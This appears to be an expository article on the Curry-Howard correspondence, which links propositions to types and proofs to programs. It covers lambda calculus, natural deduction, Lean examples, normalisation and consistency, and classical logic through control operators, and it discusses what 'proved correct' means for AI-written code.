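# The Curry-Howard correspondence and what it implies for AI-written code

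## Propositions, proofs, types and programs

The Curry-Howard correspondence, also called "propositions as types", is an exact match between logic and programming. A proposition, which is a statement that can be proved or refuted, corresponds to a type, which specifies what kind of value an expression in a programming language yields. A proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type. The correspondence is named after the American logician Haskell Curry, who noticed part of it in 1934, and the proof theorist William Howard, who worked it out in notes of 1969.

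The correspondence matters for AI-written code because several systems that check proofs about software, including Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), store each proof as an expression in a typed language and check the proof by checking the expression's type.

### Propositions and formal proofs

"8 is even" and "if it is raining, the ground is wet" are both propositions. Logicians use letters for propositions whose content does not matter to the argument, and join them with connectives. The most important connective here is implication, "A implies B".

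An ordinary mathematical proof is prose that persuades a trained reader. A formal proof is a finite structure of formulas in which every step follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. One such rule, modus ponens, yields B from A and "A implies B". The rules depend only on the shape of the formulas, so checking a formal proof takes patience but no insight, although finding one may take a great deal.

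The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn encountered this difference in his own work. Dechesne and Nederpelt recount in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his road to Automath* (2012) that he and a doctoral student were stuck on a lemma that neither could picture. De Bruijn took a sheet of paper of about half a square metre, wrote what he knew in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right, and worked from both ends, using the form of the formulas to choose each step. The completed proof just fitted on the sheet. He concluded that a computer could help with this kind of work. By 1967 he had a first version of the language that became Automath, in which people could write mathematics for a machine to check.

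### Types and functions

Programming languages sort values into types. The notation 7 : Integer means that 7 has type Integer. A function that takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B has type A → B. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if its types do not match, for instance if it passes text to a function that takes a number.

Lambda calculus is a minimal notation for functions that has only variables, function definition and function application. In λx.x, the λ introduces an input named x, and the expression after the dot is the output. So λx.x is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Writing a function before its argument applies it, so (λx.x) 7 gives 7. Since x can be a value of any type A, the function has type A → A.

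A function of two inputs takes them one at a time. The function λx.λy.x takes x and returns a second function, which ignores its input y and returns x. If x has type A and y has type B, the whole expression has type A → (B → A).

The American logician Alonzo Church devised this notation at Princeton in the early 1930s as part of a new system of logic. Two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J.B. Rosser, found that system inconsistent, as Wadler recounts in *Propositions as Types* (2015). Church later added types to rule out the inconsistency, and it is this typed version that matches logic.

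### The correspondence

If we read each arrow as "implies", A → A becomes "A implies A", and λx.x becomes its proof, in which we assume A and conclude A. Similarly, A → (B → A) becomes "A implies that B implies A", and λx.λy.x becomes its proof, in which we assume A, then B, and conclude A from the first assumption. The variables correspond to assumptions. A program in which each variable is introduced by a λ is a proof with no open assumptions.

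Wadler distinguishes three levels of the match, each deeper than the one before.

| Level | In logic | In programming |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions as types | a proposition | a type |
| Proofs as programs | a proof of the proposition | a program of that type |
| Simplification of proofs as evaluation of programs | removing a detour from the proof | running the program |

The last row is the least obvious. Suppose someone has a proof a of A, then proves "A implies A" and uses modus ponens to derive A again. The longer proof is valid but roundabout. Written as a program, it is (λx.x) a, which evaluates to a, the direct proof. Removing the detour from the proof is the same operation on the same symbols as executing the function call.

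For a logic that has implication as its only connective, the match between proofs and programs is a theorem. Howard (1969), in *The formulae-as-types notion of construction*, showed that any derivation of a formula yields a term of the corresponding type, and that any such term yields a derivation. ("Term" is the logician's word for an expression of a typed language, so under the correspondence a term is both a program and a proof.)

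A type is only a claim until someone supplies a term of that type. Quanta Magazine's *The Deep Link Equating Math Proofs and Computer Programs* offers the type "Raining → GroundIsWet" as an example. Proving it requires a function that turns any evidence of rain into evidence of wet ground. A type with at least one term is called inhabited, and the inhabited types correspond to the provable propositions. For arbitrary A and B, the typed lambda calculus has no term of type A → B, which is correct because one proposition need not imply another.

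Programs that differ in ways programmers care about can also prove the same proposition. Both λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y have type A → (A → A), so both prove "A implies that A implies A", but the first program returns its first input and the second returns its second. Similarly, the type of functions from natural numbers to natural numbers corresponds to a trivial proposition, because a function that always returns 0 has that type. A brilliant algorithm of the same type proves nothing more. In a language where every program finishes, any program that passes the type checker is a proof, though often of a trivial proposition. Expressing a claim such as "this function sorts its input" requires dependent types, which can mention values, as in "lists of length n".

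### How the idea developed

The correspondence grew out of a disagreement about what implication means. In classical logic, "A implies B" amounts to "A is false or B is true". *Propositions as types* (Paulson, 2023) gives the odd example "If Caesar was a chain-smoker then mice kill cats", which classical logic counts as true because Caesar did not smoke. The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer and his student Arend Heyting, both intuitionists, held that to assert a proposition is to know how to prove it by a construction. For them, a proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, which makes it a function.

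Historians find this reading implicit in Brouwer's writings of 1907 and 1908, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic*. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published a similar account in terms of problems and their solutions, and Heyting later gave the precise form. *Intuitionism and Intuitionistic Logic* dates these to 1932 and 1934. The reading is usually called the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov (BHK) interpretation.

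Curry studied combinators, a handful of basic functions that combine to form other functions without using variables. In 1934 he observed that their types, read as propositions, were all provable. For example, the combinator λx.λy.x has the type A → (B → A), which is a standard axiom in the logic of implication.

Howard had his central insight in the summer of 1966, while trying to turn Brouwer's notion of a construction into ordinary mathematics. He wrote it up by hand in January 1969, and photocopies circulated until the notes were published in 1980, in a volume for Curry's eightieth birthday. In the notes, Howard attributes half of his motivation to Curry's observation and the other half to William Tait, who had found that simplifying a logical derivation matches simplifying a lambda term. This contradicts Quanta Magazine, which credits Curry and Howard with independent discoveries. Howard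 added a systematic account that covered "and", "or" and a good part of arithmetic. In his preface, he calls the notion of construction in the notes "certainly too crude" for the intuitionistic mathematics he had hoped to interpret. He later said that the logicians Georg Kreisel and Kurt Gödel agreed, and that this was why he had left the notes unpublished. Howard died in Chicago on 13 March 2026, aged 99.

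De Bruijn reached the same idea independently of Howard. He had learned the intuitionists' reading of implication from Heyting, once his colleague in Amsterdam, and in Automath he treated both proofs and mathematical objects as things that have types. His own summary, *The design of Automath*, describes "proofs as objects" as part of the system from the start. The project's main test was Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a textbook that builds up the number system from its axioms. In October 1975 a computer in Eindhoven finished checking a 13,433-line translation of the entire book.

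The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf heard the idea from Howard at a conference in 1968 and built a foundation for mathematics on it. In Martin-Löf's *Intuitionistic theory of types* (1972), a proposition is the type of its proofs. The proof assistant Agda is based on his theory. Automath inspired Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet's calculus of constructions, on which Rocq is based, and Lean uses a slightly modified version of Rocq's type theory, as Geuvers and Nederpelt explain in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (2022).

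### Proof assistants and their kernels

Automath checked finished text, while a proof assistant also helps to write it. The user states a proposition and then issues short commands, called tactics, such as "assume the hypothesis" or "apply that lemma", and the software fills in the detail. In Lean and Rocq, the result is a proof term, a complete proof stored as a term. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* prove modus ponens step by step and then print the result, `fun f p => f p`. This is Lean's notation for λf.λp.f p, the function that takes a proof f of "P implies Q" and a proof p of P, and applies f to p.

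The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that checks proofs. It takes a proof term and a proposition and checks that the term has the proposition as its type. The rest of the assistant, including the tactics and the library of earlier theorems, may contain bugs without letting a false theorem through, because whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel. *Advanced Lean*, from the same lecture course, calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. It is useful because one checker works for every proof. According to Dechesne and Nederpelt, the Landau translation filled about 500 pages, while the code that checked it took up only a few. (Geuvers and Nederpelt call the same checker a large program, so the figure should be treated with some caution.) Users can also export proof terms from Lean, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes, and check them with a separate program without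 trusting Lean's higher-level features.

Computers can check proofs without using the correspondence. People often assume otherwise, and Paulson, one of the developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, objects strongly to that assumption. Isabelle and the related HOL systems instead have a protected data type of theorems, and only functions that carry out the rules of the logic can produce a value of that type. Paulson adds that all the main proof assistants, including Rocq and Agda, keep propositions distinct from other types or at least allow it. De Bruijn had already found the reason for this distinction in Automath, where the logarithm of 3 needed a second input, a proof that 3 is greater than 0. No mathematician wants the value of a logarithm to depend on which proof is used, so de Bruijn treated all proofs of one proposition as equal. Paulson thinks this gives up the intuitionists' idea,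 since the structure of the construction no longer matters.

Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, nevertheless teaches the subject under the heading "Propositions as Types", and puts assertions and proofs in the same language as definitions. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Lean sets propositions apart and ignores differences between their proofs, but a proof in Lean is still a term, and the kernel accepts it by checking its type. Lean relies on this part of the correspondence whenever it checks a proof, although Isabelle checks proofs without it.

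### What "proved correct" means

Suppose an AI system writes a sorting function in Lean, and its vendor says the function "is proved correct". Lean's kernel has checked the function's type, which is that it takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. That check shows almost nothing about whether the function sorts correctly, since a function that always returns the empty list has the same type.

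The specification is a separate proposition: for every input list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers, each as often as before. Along with the function, the AI must supply a proof term whose type is the specification, and the kernel checks that term. If the kernel accepts the term and has no bugs, the specification follows from the definitions it uses and any axioms used in the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI or read its proof, because the kernel checks every term the same way, whoever wrote it.

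Somebody still has to read the specification. If it had required only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns the empty list would have satisfied it, and the AI could have attached a valid proof. De Bruijn described his checker as "just a careful reader of well-presented finished material", and a checker of this kind can't detect whether the specification matches what the customer wanted. The kernel also doesn't check the machine code that a compiler later makes from the function, or the computer that runs it.

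Anyone who reads the vendor's announcement should ask for the exact proposition, because nobody can check the claim without it. They should also ask for the name of the checker that accepted the proof, the list of axioms, and some reason to think that the running program is the one the proposition describes.

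## Proving an implication by writing a function

The proof term that comes with a verified sorting function may be thousands of symbols long, but a handful of rules is enough to build it. Implication needs only two, one for proving "A implies B" and one for using it. Both belong to natural deduction, a system of logic that the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published in 1935. Each connective in natural deduction has introduction rules, for proving a proposition of that form, and elimination rules, for drawing conclusions from one.

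### The rules for implication

To prove "A implies B", we assume A and derive B. We then discharge the assumption, meaning the conclusion A → B no longer depends on it. This is the introduction rule for implication, and the elimination rule is modus ponens.

Logicians write Γ ⊢ B for "B follows from the assumptions in Γ". If nothing stands before the ⊢, there are no assumptions. The typing rules of lambda calculus use the same notation, except that a term stands in front of each type and Γ lists variables with their types.

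| Rule | In logic | In programming |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Γ, A ⊢ A | Γ, x : A ⊢ x : A |
| Introduction | from Γ, A ⊢ B, conclude Γ ⊢ A → B | from Γ, x : A ⊢ M : B, conclude Γ ⊢ λx.M : A → B |
| Elimination | from Γ ⊢ A → B and Γ ⊢ A, conclude Γ ⊢ B | from Γ ⊢ M : A → B and Γ ⊢ N : A, conclude Γ ⊢ M N : B |

Sørensen and Urzyczyn's *Lectures on the Curry-Howard Isomorphism* presents both systems in this form. Deleting the terms from the right-hand column leaves the left-hand column, and Wadler makes the same observation about Gentzen's and Church's own rules. Discharging an assumption corresponds to putting λx in front of a term, which turns the free variable x into an input. A proof may use an assumption once, several times or not at all, and a function may do the same with its input.

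Different programs can correspond to the same derivation, because Γ in the logic column is a set of propositions and can't contain the same proposition twice. For example, λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y both prove A → (A → A), but they share a single derivation in the logic. Sørensen and Urzyczyn treat the typed terms as a more detailed version of the logic, because the name of a variable shows which of the two assumptions a proof uses.

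### Deriving the identity function

Written out with these rules, the proof of A → A takes two steps.

| Step | Formula | Term | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ⊢ A | x : A ⊢ x : A | assumption |
| 2 | ⊢ A → A | ⊢ λx.x : A → A | introduction |

The identity function records this derivation in compressed form. Its variable x marks the use of the assumption rule, and its λ marks the use of the introduction rule. In longer proofs, each application of one term to another marks a use of modus ponens. A checker given only the term and the claimed type can therefore rebuild the derivation and confirm each step.

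We can read a proof from a term without guessing only if the term states the type of each input, as in λx:A.x. The bare term λx.x has the type A → A, but it also has the type (A → A) → (A → A), because x could itself be a function. Once the input types are written in and the types of any free variables are fixed, each well-typed term has exactly one type and one derivation.

### Unused assumptions and chained implications

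The proof of A → (B → A) has one more step, because there are two assumptions to discharge.

| Step | Formula | Term | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B ⊢ A | x : A, y : B ⊢ x : A | assumption |
| 2 | A ⊢ B → A | x : A ⊢ λy.x : B → A | introduction |
| 3 | ⊢ A → (B → A) | ⊢ λx.λy.x : A → (B → A) | introduction |

Step 2 discharges B although the proof never used it, and the corresponding function ignores its input y.

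Unlike these two proofs, the proof that implications can be chained needs modus ponens. If B implies C, and A implies B, then A implies C. As a single proposition, this is (B → C) → ((A → B) → (A → C)).

The proof is easiest to find by working backwards from the goal. The goal is an implication, so we assume its left side, f : B → C. The right side is also an implication, so we assume g : A → B, and then x : A for the same reason. We now have to produce a C. Only f returns a C, and it takes a B, which we can get only by applying g to an A. Since x is an A, the result is f (g x), and the derivation in forward order is as follows.

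| Step | Term and type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g x : B | elimination, from g : A → B and x : A |
| 2 | f (g x) : C | elimination, from f : B → C and step 1 |
| 3 | λx.f (g x) : A → C | introduction, discharging x |
| 4 | λg.λx.f (g x) : (A → B) → (A → C) | introduction, discharging g |
| 5 | λf.λg.λx.f (g x) : (B → C) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) | introduction, discharging f |

Programmers know this function as composition, which runs g on the input and then f on the result. The types left no real choice at any step. Longer proofs do offer choices, and choosing correctly is the hard part of finding a proof.

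### The same proofs in Lean

Lean writes λx.M as `fun x => M`, and `Prop` is its type of propositions. Arrows group to the right, so `p → q → p` means p → (q → p). The curly brackets mark inputs that Lean fills in automatically.

```lean
theorem t0 {p : Prop} : p → p :=
  fun hp => hp

theorem t1 {p q : Prop} : p → q → p :=
  fun hp => fun _ => hp

theorem t2 {p q r : Prop} (f : q → r) (g : p → q) : p → r :=
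  fun x => f (g x)
```

Each theorem has a name, a proposition after the colon, and a proof term after `:=`. In `t2`, the assumptions f and g are to the left of the colon, which has the same effect as discharging them with `fun`. According to Lean's textbook, the `theorem` command is a version of `def`, the command for defining ordinary functions, and the kernel's type checker treats the two alike. Rocq works similarly. In the UW PLSE blog post *Understanding Curry-Howard through Rocq*, a doctoral researcher in programming languages describes having long read the colon and the arrow one way in definitions and another way in lemmas, before realising that each symbol has only one meaning.

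The backwards search for `t2` can also go into Lean directly, as a list of tactics:

```lean
theorem t2' {p q r : Prop} (f : q → r) (g : p → q) : p → r := by
  intro x
  apply f
  apply g
  exact x
```

The command `intro x` applies the introduction rule and leaves r as the goal. Then `apply f` changes the goal to q, `apply g` changes it to p, and `exact x` supplies the p. The resulting proof term is `fun x => f (g x)`, the same as before.

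### The older proof from K and S

Before Gentzen, logicians usually worked in a style that takes its name from the German mathematician David Hilbert, with several axioms and very few rules. For implication, modus ponens is the only rule, and there are two axioms:

- K: A → (B → A)
- S: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Both are patterns, so A, B and C can stand for any propositions. We have no rule for making an assumption and discharging it later, so even proving A → A takes five lines. D can be any proposition.

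| Line | Formula | Reason | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A → ((D → A) → A)) → ((A → (D → A)) → (A → A)) | axiom S | S |
| 2 | A → ((D → A) → A) | axiom K | K |
| 3 | (A → (D → A)) → (A → A) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 | S K |
| 4 | A → (D → A) | axiom K | K |
| 5 | A → A | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 | S K K |

The last column uses two of Curry's combinators, K and S, whose types are the two axioms. K is λx.λy.x again. S is λx.λy.λz.x z (y z), which passes its third input to each of the first two and applies the first result to the second. Since modus ponens corresponds to function application, the five-line proof is the program S K K.

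If we give this program an input a, S hands a to both copies of K:

S K K a ⟶ K a (K a) ⟶ a

The second step holds because K returns its first input, a, and discards its second, K a. So S K K behaves as the identity function. If we write S and K as lambda terms, S K K simplifies to λz.z even without an input, so the five-line proof simplifies to the two-step derivation.

The French logician Jacques Herbrand showed in 1930 that Hilbert-style proofs can do without assumptions in general. By his deduction theorem, if B follows from some assumptions together with A, then A → B follows from the other assumptions alone. The proof of the theorem is a procedure for rewriting a derivation line by line. On the programming side, the same procedure removes every λ from a term by three replacements:

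- λx.x becomes S K K.
- λx.M becomes K M if x does not occur in M.
- Otherwise, λx.M N becomes S (λx.M) (λx.N), and the procedure continues with the two smaller functions.

The results are correct but long. The procedure turns λx.λy.x into S (K K) (S K K), which uses six combinators to do what K does alone. Paulson, who dislikes S and K as a proof system, describes the growth as exponential. This is true of the crudest translation, which uses S even where x does not occur, but the second replacement above keeps the growth lower. Either way, natural deduction is far easier to write in, and proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq store lambda terms instead of combinators.

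### Removing a detour by running the program

A detour in a proof is an introduction step followed immediately by the elimination of what it introduced. For an implication A → B, the corresponding program is a function applied directly to an argument, (λx.M) N. Running it replaces x in M with N, which corresponds to replacing each use of the assumption A with the actual proof of A.

Such detours are common in ordinary mathematical writing, because every lemma is one. The Lean command `have` proves a lemma in the middle of a proof. The following example proves p → p in a deliberately roundabout way, by proving p → p as a lemma and then using the lemma twice.

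```lean
example {p : Prop} : p → p :=
  have h : p → p := fun y => y
  fun x => h (h x)
```

Lean's textbook explains that `have` stands for a function applied to the lemma's proof. So this proof is the first line below, and running it takes three steps:

1. (λh.λx.h (h x)) (λy.y)
2. λx.(λy.y) ((λy.y) x)
3. λx.(λy.y) x
4. λx.x

The first step copies the lemma's proof into both places that used it. Each copy then forms a new detour, and the remaining steps remove the detours one at a time, leaving the direct proof of A → A.

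Copying can make a proof much longer before it gets simpler, and the proof may never get shorter. Sørensen and Urzyczyn give an exercise showing that the number of steps is at most a tower of r twos with d at the top, where d is the depth of the term and r measures how deeply arrows nest in the types of the functions that form detours. For d = 5, the bound is 32 when r is 1, about 4.3 billion when r is 2, and 2 to the power of about 4.3 billion when r is 3. A theorem by the logician Richard Statman implies that such towers are unavoidable in general, because no tower of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide whether two typed terms are equal.

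For this reason nobody removes all the lemmas from a serious proof. A checker doesn't need them removed, because it only has to establish that the term has the right type. Lean marks the proofs of theorems as irreducible, a hint to the rest of the system that it should normally not unfold them.

### Every typed program finishes

The terms used so far in this section belong to the simply typed lambda calculus, which builds terms from variables, λ and application, and builds types with arrows. A term with no detours is in normal form, and reaching that form is called normalisation. Every term in this calculus has a normal form of the same type.

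Alan Turing and the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz independently found the idea behind a short proof. The height of a type is how deeply its arrows nest, so A has height 0, A → A has height 1, and (A → A) → (A → A) has height 2. The height of a detour is the height of its function's type. Each term gets a pair of numbers: the greatest height of any detour in it, and how many detours have that height. A term in normal form has no detours, so its pair is (0, 0).

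Now remove the rightmost detour among those of greatest height. This can add detours in two ways:

- It can create new ones. A new detour always involves a function whose type is either the input type or the output type of the function just applied. Both are smaller than the whole type, so the new detour has a lower height.
- It can copy old ones that lie inside the argument. But everything in the argument stands further to the right, so any detours there must already have a lower height.

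Either way, the term now has one fewer detour of the greatest height. This lowers the second number in the pair or, if that was the last detour of its height, the first. The pairs cannot keep decreasing forever, so the process ends. In the example with the silly lemma, the pairs are (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

This argument relies on a carefully chosen order of steps. A harder proof, using William Tait's method, shows that every order finishes, and a theorem of Church and Rosser shows that every order leads to the same normal form. So a typed program of this kind gives the same result whatever strategy the computer uses to run it.

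Types achieve this by ruling out self-application. In the term λx.x x, the variable x would need both type A and type A → B, so A would have to equal A → B, but no finite type can contain itself. Without types, (λx.x x) (λx.x x) is a legal program that turns into itself at every step. A later section explains the trouble such programs cause for logic.

The guarantee greatly limits what the language can express. Church represented a number n as a function that applies another function n times, so two is λf.λx.f (f x), the same term that used the lemma twice above. If all numbers have the type (A → A) → (A → A), the language can add, multiply and test for zero. Helmut Schwichtenberg proved that it can compute only what these operations and constants can express, so it cannot even subtract 1. Proof assistants use much richer type theories, in which ordinary arithmetic is possible, but each needs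 its own argument that the logic is sound.

### Why "false" has no proof

Logicians first became interested in normalisation because they could use it to prove that a logic is consistent. In an inconsistent logic every proposition has a proof, so having a proof means nothing. Showing that one proposition has no proof is enough to rule this out. The usual choice is "false", written ⊥, which has no introduction rule.

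Suppose that some term of type ⊥ existed, with no open variables, so that it was a proof resting on no assumptions. We could run it. It would finish, and the result would still have type ⊥ and no open variables. A finished term can have only two shapes:

- It may begin with λ. Then its type is an arrow type, which ⊥ is not.
- It may consist of a variable, possibly applied to other terms. Then that variable is open, which contradicts the assumption that there are none.

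So no such term exists, and the logic of implication is consistent.

Most logics also include the rule that anything follows from "false". Howard adds this rule by introducing a constant of type ⊥ → A for each A, and leaves the proof of consistency as an exercise. The constants allow a third shape, in which a constant is applied to a finished term of type ⊥. But that inner term would have to contain a smaller finished term of type ⊥, and so on without end, which is impossible in a finite term.

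Gentzen's original 1935 argument used the same idea without programs. He showed that a proof without detours contains only its assumptions, its conclusion and their parts. Since "false" has no parts, such a proof of "false" from no assumptions would have nothing to derive it from.

Howard extended the method to a substantial part of arithmetic and showed that normalisation implies consistency there too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that its own proofs normalise either. The theorem also applies to Lean, so confidence in Lean's logic has to come from arguments made outside that logic.

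The argument also covers only terms with no added assumptions. Lean's users may declare an axiom of any type, including `False`:

```lean
axiom bad : False
theorem nonsense : 1 = 0 := bad.elim
```

The kernel correctly accepts this because 1 = 0 follows from the axiom, so the list of axioms behind a proof matters.

### Implications that no function proves

The proposition p → q has no proof for arbitrary p and q, though beginners sometimes expect one because it looks simpler than p → (q → p). On the Lean community's chat forum (2024), a learner offered `fun hp : p => fun hq : q => hq` as a proof of p → q. Lean reported a type mismatch, because that term proves p → (q → q). The learner could not find a term that would fit, and another user replied that none exists, because it would have to turn a proof of an arbitrary p into a proof of an unrelated q.

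A type mismatch means only that one particular term is not a proof of A → B, and some other term might still be one. Normalisation lets us rule out all of them at once, because if A → B had a proof, it would have one in normal form. That term would have to be λx.M, where x has type A and M has type B. M cannot begin with λ, because B is not an arrow type, so it must begin with x, the only variable available. But x has type A and is not a function, so it can't yield a B, and therefore A → B has no proof.

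The same method settles a more surprising case, Peirce's law, which is ((A → B) → A) → A. Ordinary truth tables make it true for every choice of A and B, and it belongs to classical logic, which needs more than the rules above. Howard remarks that normalisation gives an easy proof that these rules cannot derive it. The search runs as follows:

1. The term must be λf.M, where f has type (A → B) → A and M has type A.
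2. The only variable available is f, so M must be f N, where N has type A → B.
3. N cannot begin with f, because f yields only an A. So N must be λx.P, where x has type A and P has type B.
4. The available variables are now f and x. Both yield only an A, so nothing can begin P.

Sørensen and Urzyczyn also show, without using terms, that the rules cannot prove Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A. They read each proposition as an open region of the plane, meaning one that does not include its boundary. X → Y is then the largest open region whose overlap with X lies inside Y. Under this reading, every proposition that the rules can prove is the whole plane. Let A be the plane with one point missing, and let B be empty. A → B is the largest open region that does not overlap A. Only the missing point is outside A, and a single point is not an open region, so A → B is empty. An empty region lies inside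 any region, so (A → B) → A is the whole plane. Peirce's law is then equal to A, which lacks a point, so the rules cannot prove it.

For propositions built only from implication, a computer can always finish such a search, provided that it stops when a goal repeats. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Once a logic includes "for all" and "there exists", no algorithm can decide in every case whether a proof exists. If a person or an AI system fails to find a proof in such a logic, that does not show that the proposition is unprovable.

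## The other logical connectives, quantifiers and classical logic

Implication alone can't express a specification like the one for the sorting function. We also need "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Each corresponds to a kind of type, with its own introduction and elimination rules.

### "And", "or", "false" and "not"

A proof of "A and B", written A ∧ B, is a pair ⟨a, b⟩ of a proof of A and a proof of B. To use the pair, we take its first or second part. So the program λp.⟨second p, first p⟩ proves that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A. Wadler points out that this program must swap the two parts, even though the difference between A ∧ B and B ∧ A looks trivial in logic.

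A proof of "A or B", written A ∨ B, is a tagged value. It is either left a, where a proves A, or right b, where b proves B. To prove C from a proof x of A ∨ B, we need a function for each side, F : A → C and G : B → C. The expression case x F G applies F or G, depending on the tag of x, and yields a proof of C. Mathematicians call this proof by cases.

These rules bring new kinds of detour, and removing one is again a step in running the program:

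- first ⟨M, N⟩ becomes M, and second ⟨M, N⟩ becomes N.
- case (left M) F G becomes F M, and case (right M) F G becomes G M.

"False", or ⊥, corresponds to the empty type, which has no values. Its elimination rule turns a value of type ⊥ into a value of any type. No program ever runs this rule, but programmers can use it to fill in branches that can't be reached. Lean's reference manual gives the example of a function that labels numbers below 11 "Small", numbers above 13 "Large", and odd numbers in between "Odd", which leaves only 12. If the next branch is for numbers other than 12, the programmer can apply the rule to a proof of `False` there instead of supplying a label.

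"Not A", written ¬A, is A → ⊥, so a refutation of A is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of ⊥ ("false"). The law of contraposition, (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A), has the proof λf.λg.λx.g (f x). This is function composition from the previous section, with the first two inputs swapped and ⊥ as the final type.

In Lean, `Or.inl` and `Or.inr` are the tags left and right:

```lean
example {p q : Prop} : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
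  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩

example {p q : Prop} : p ∨ q → q ∨ p :=
  fun h => h.elim Or.inr Or.inl

example {p q : Prop} : (p → q) → ¬q → ¬p :=
  fun f g x => g (f x)
```

### "For all", "there exists" and dependent types

A property of numbers, such as being even, is a function from numbers to propositions. It maps 8 to "8 is even" and 9 to "9 is even". Since propositions are types, "8 is even" is a type that mentions a value. Such types are called dependent types. According to Wadler, the first half of Howard's notes matched connectives with types, both already well understood, and the second half proposed the new dependent types to match "for all" and "there exists".

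A proof of ∀x, B(x) ("for all x, B(x)") is a function that takes any value x and returns a proof of B(x), so the type of its output depends on the input. If B doesn't mention x, the function has an ordinary function type, so implication is a special case of "for all". The Lean theorem `t0` in the previous section is a "for all" statement, since its full type is `∀ {p : Prop}, p → p`.

A proof of ∃x, B(x), read "there exists an x with B(x)", is a pair ⟨w, h⟩, where w is a value called the witness and h is a proof of B(w). The type of h can depend on the value of w. When it doesn't, the pair is an ordinary pair, as for "and".

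```lean
example : ∃ n : Nat, 4 + 5 = n :=
  ⟨9, rfl⟩

example : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

In the first example, `rfl` is the proof that anything equals itself, and the kernel accepts it after computing that 4 + 5 is 9. The second is a function that takes a number and returns a larger number and a proof that it is larger.

The following table completes the dictionary, with a small term for each entry.

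| Proposition | What a proof is | Example of a proof | What the example proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | a function from A to B | λx.x | A → A |
| A ∧ B | a pair | λp.first p | A ∧ B → A |
| A ∨ B | a tagged value | λx.left x | A → A ∨ B |
| ⊥ | nothing, since the type is empty | λx.absurd x, where absurd is the elimination rule | ⊥ → A |
| ¬A | a function from A to ⊥ | λx.λf.f x | A → ¬¬A |
| ∀x, B(x) | a function whose output type depends on its input | λn.rfl | every n equals itself |
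| ∃x, B(x) | a witness and a proof about it | ⟨9, rfl⟩ | some n equals 4 + 5 |

Under this reading, theorems can contain algorithms. A proof that every list has a sorted version with the same numbers would be a verified sorting program, which takes a list and returns a sorted one with a proof that the result is right. Lean's textbook notes that for most of the history of mathematics, people could usually extract an algorithm from a theorem of this form. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to use styles of argument that leave the algorithm out.

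### Excluded middle

Under the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A holds for every proposition A. Classical logic accepts this law, but the intuitionists rejected it because it does not show which side holds. Wadler illustrates their view with Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Gondoliers*, in which Casilda learns that she is married to one of two gondoliers, but nobody knows which. An intuitionist would not accept this claim until someone identified the husband.

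A program of type A ∨ ¬A would have to return a tag that indicates whether A holds. Let A be the proposition that a given lambda term has a normal form, meaning that running the term eventually finishes. A function that returned the correct tag for every term would solve the halting problem, and Church showed in 1936 that no lambda term can do this.

The method of the previous section also rules out such a program. A finished proof of A ∨ ¬A with no open variables would have to be left M or right N. But M would be a proof of an arbitrary proposition and N a refutation of one, and neither exists. This is why the original correspondence fits intuitionistic logic, in which every proof of an "or" can be simplified to the form left M or right N.

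Intuitionistic logic doesn't refute excluded middle, however. It even proves ¬¬(A ∨ ¬A). To prove this, we assume j : ¬(A ∨ ¬A) and derive ⊥.

| Step | Term and type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left a : A ∨ ¬A | from an assumption a : A |
| 2 | j (left a) : ⊥ | applying j |
| 3 | λa.j (left a) : ¬A | discharging a |
| 4 | right (λa.j (left a)) : A ∨ ¬A | from step 3 |
| 5 | j (right (λa.j (left a))) : ⊥ | applying j again |
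| 6 | λj.j (right (λa.j (left a))) : ¬¬(A ∨ ¬A) | discharging j |

Intuitionistic logic lacks double negation elimination, the rule that derives A from ¬¬A. No lambda term turns a proof of ¬¬A into a proof of A for arbitrary A. Adding the rule gives classical logic, as does adding excluded middle or Peirce's law.

### Classical proofs as programs that jump

For two decades after Howard's notes, most researchers believed that classical proofs in general had no computational content. In 1990 the computer scientist Timothy Griffin showed in *A Formulae-as-Types Notion of Control* that they do have such content if programs can jump.

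In the programming language Scheme, the operator call/cc lets a program save its continuation, which is everything that remains to be done with the value it is now computing. In 1 + (2 × M), for example, the continuation of M doubles its result and adds one. Griffin used a closely related operator, C. Evaluating C(M) abandons the current continuation and passes it to M as a function k. If M later calls k with a value, the program drops whatever it is doing and resumes the saved continuation with that value. So 1 + (2 × C(λk.k 3)) evaluates to 7.

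Griffin worked out the type of C from this behaviour:

1. Suppose the saved continuation expects a value of type A, and the whole program has type B. Then k has type A → B.
2. M applied to k replaces the whole program, so M has type (A → B) → B.
3. M may ignore k, in which case an expression of type B stands where the program expected an A, and A can be any type.
4. If B were provable, every proposition would therefore be provable. So B has to be ⊥.

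If M has type ¬¬A, then C(M) has type A, which is double negation elimination. But no complete program has type ⊥, so the rule for C would never apply. Griffin solved this problem by wrapping each program M as C(λk.k M), so that the part inside the wrapper has type ⊥.

Applying C to the term from step 6 gives a program for excluded middle:

C(λj.j (right (λa.j (left a))))

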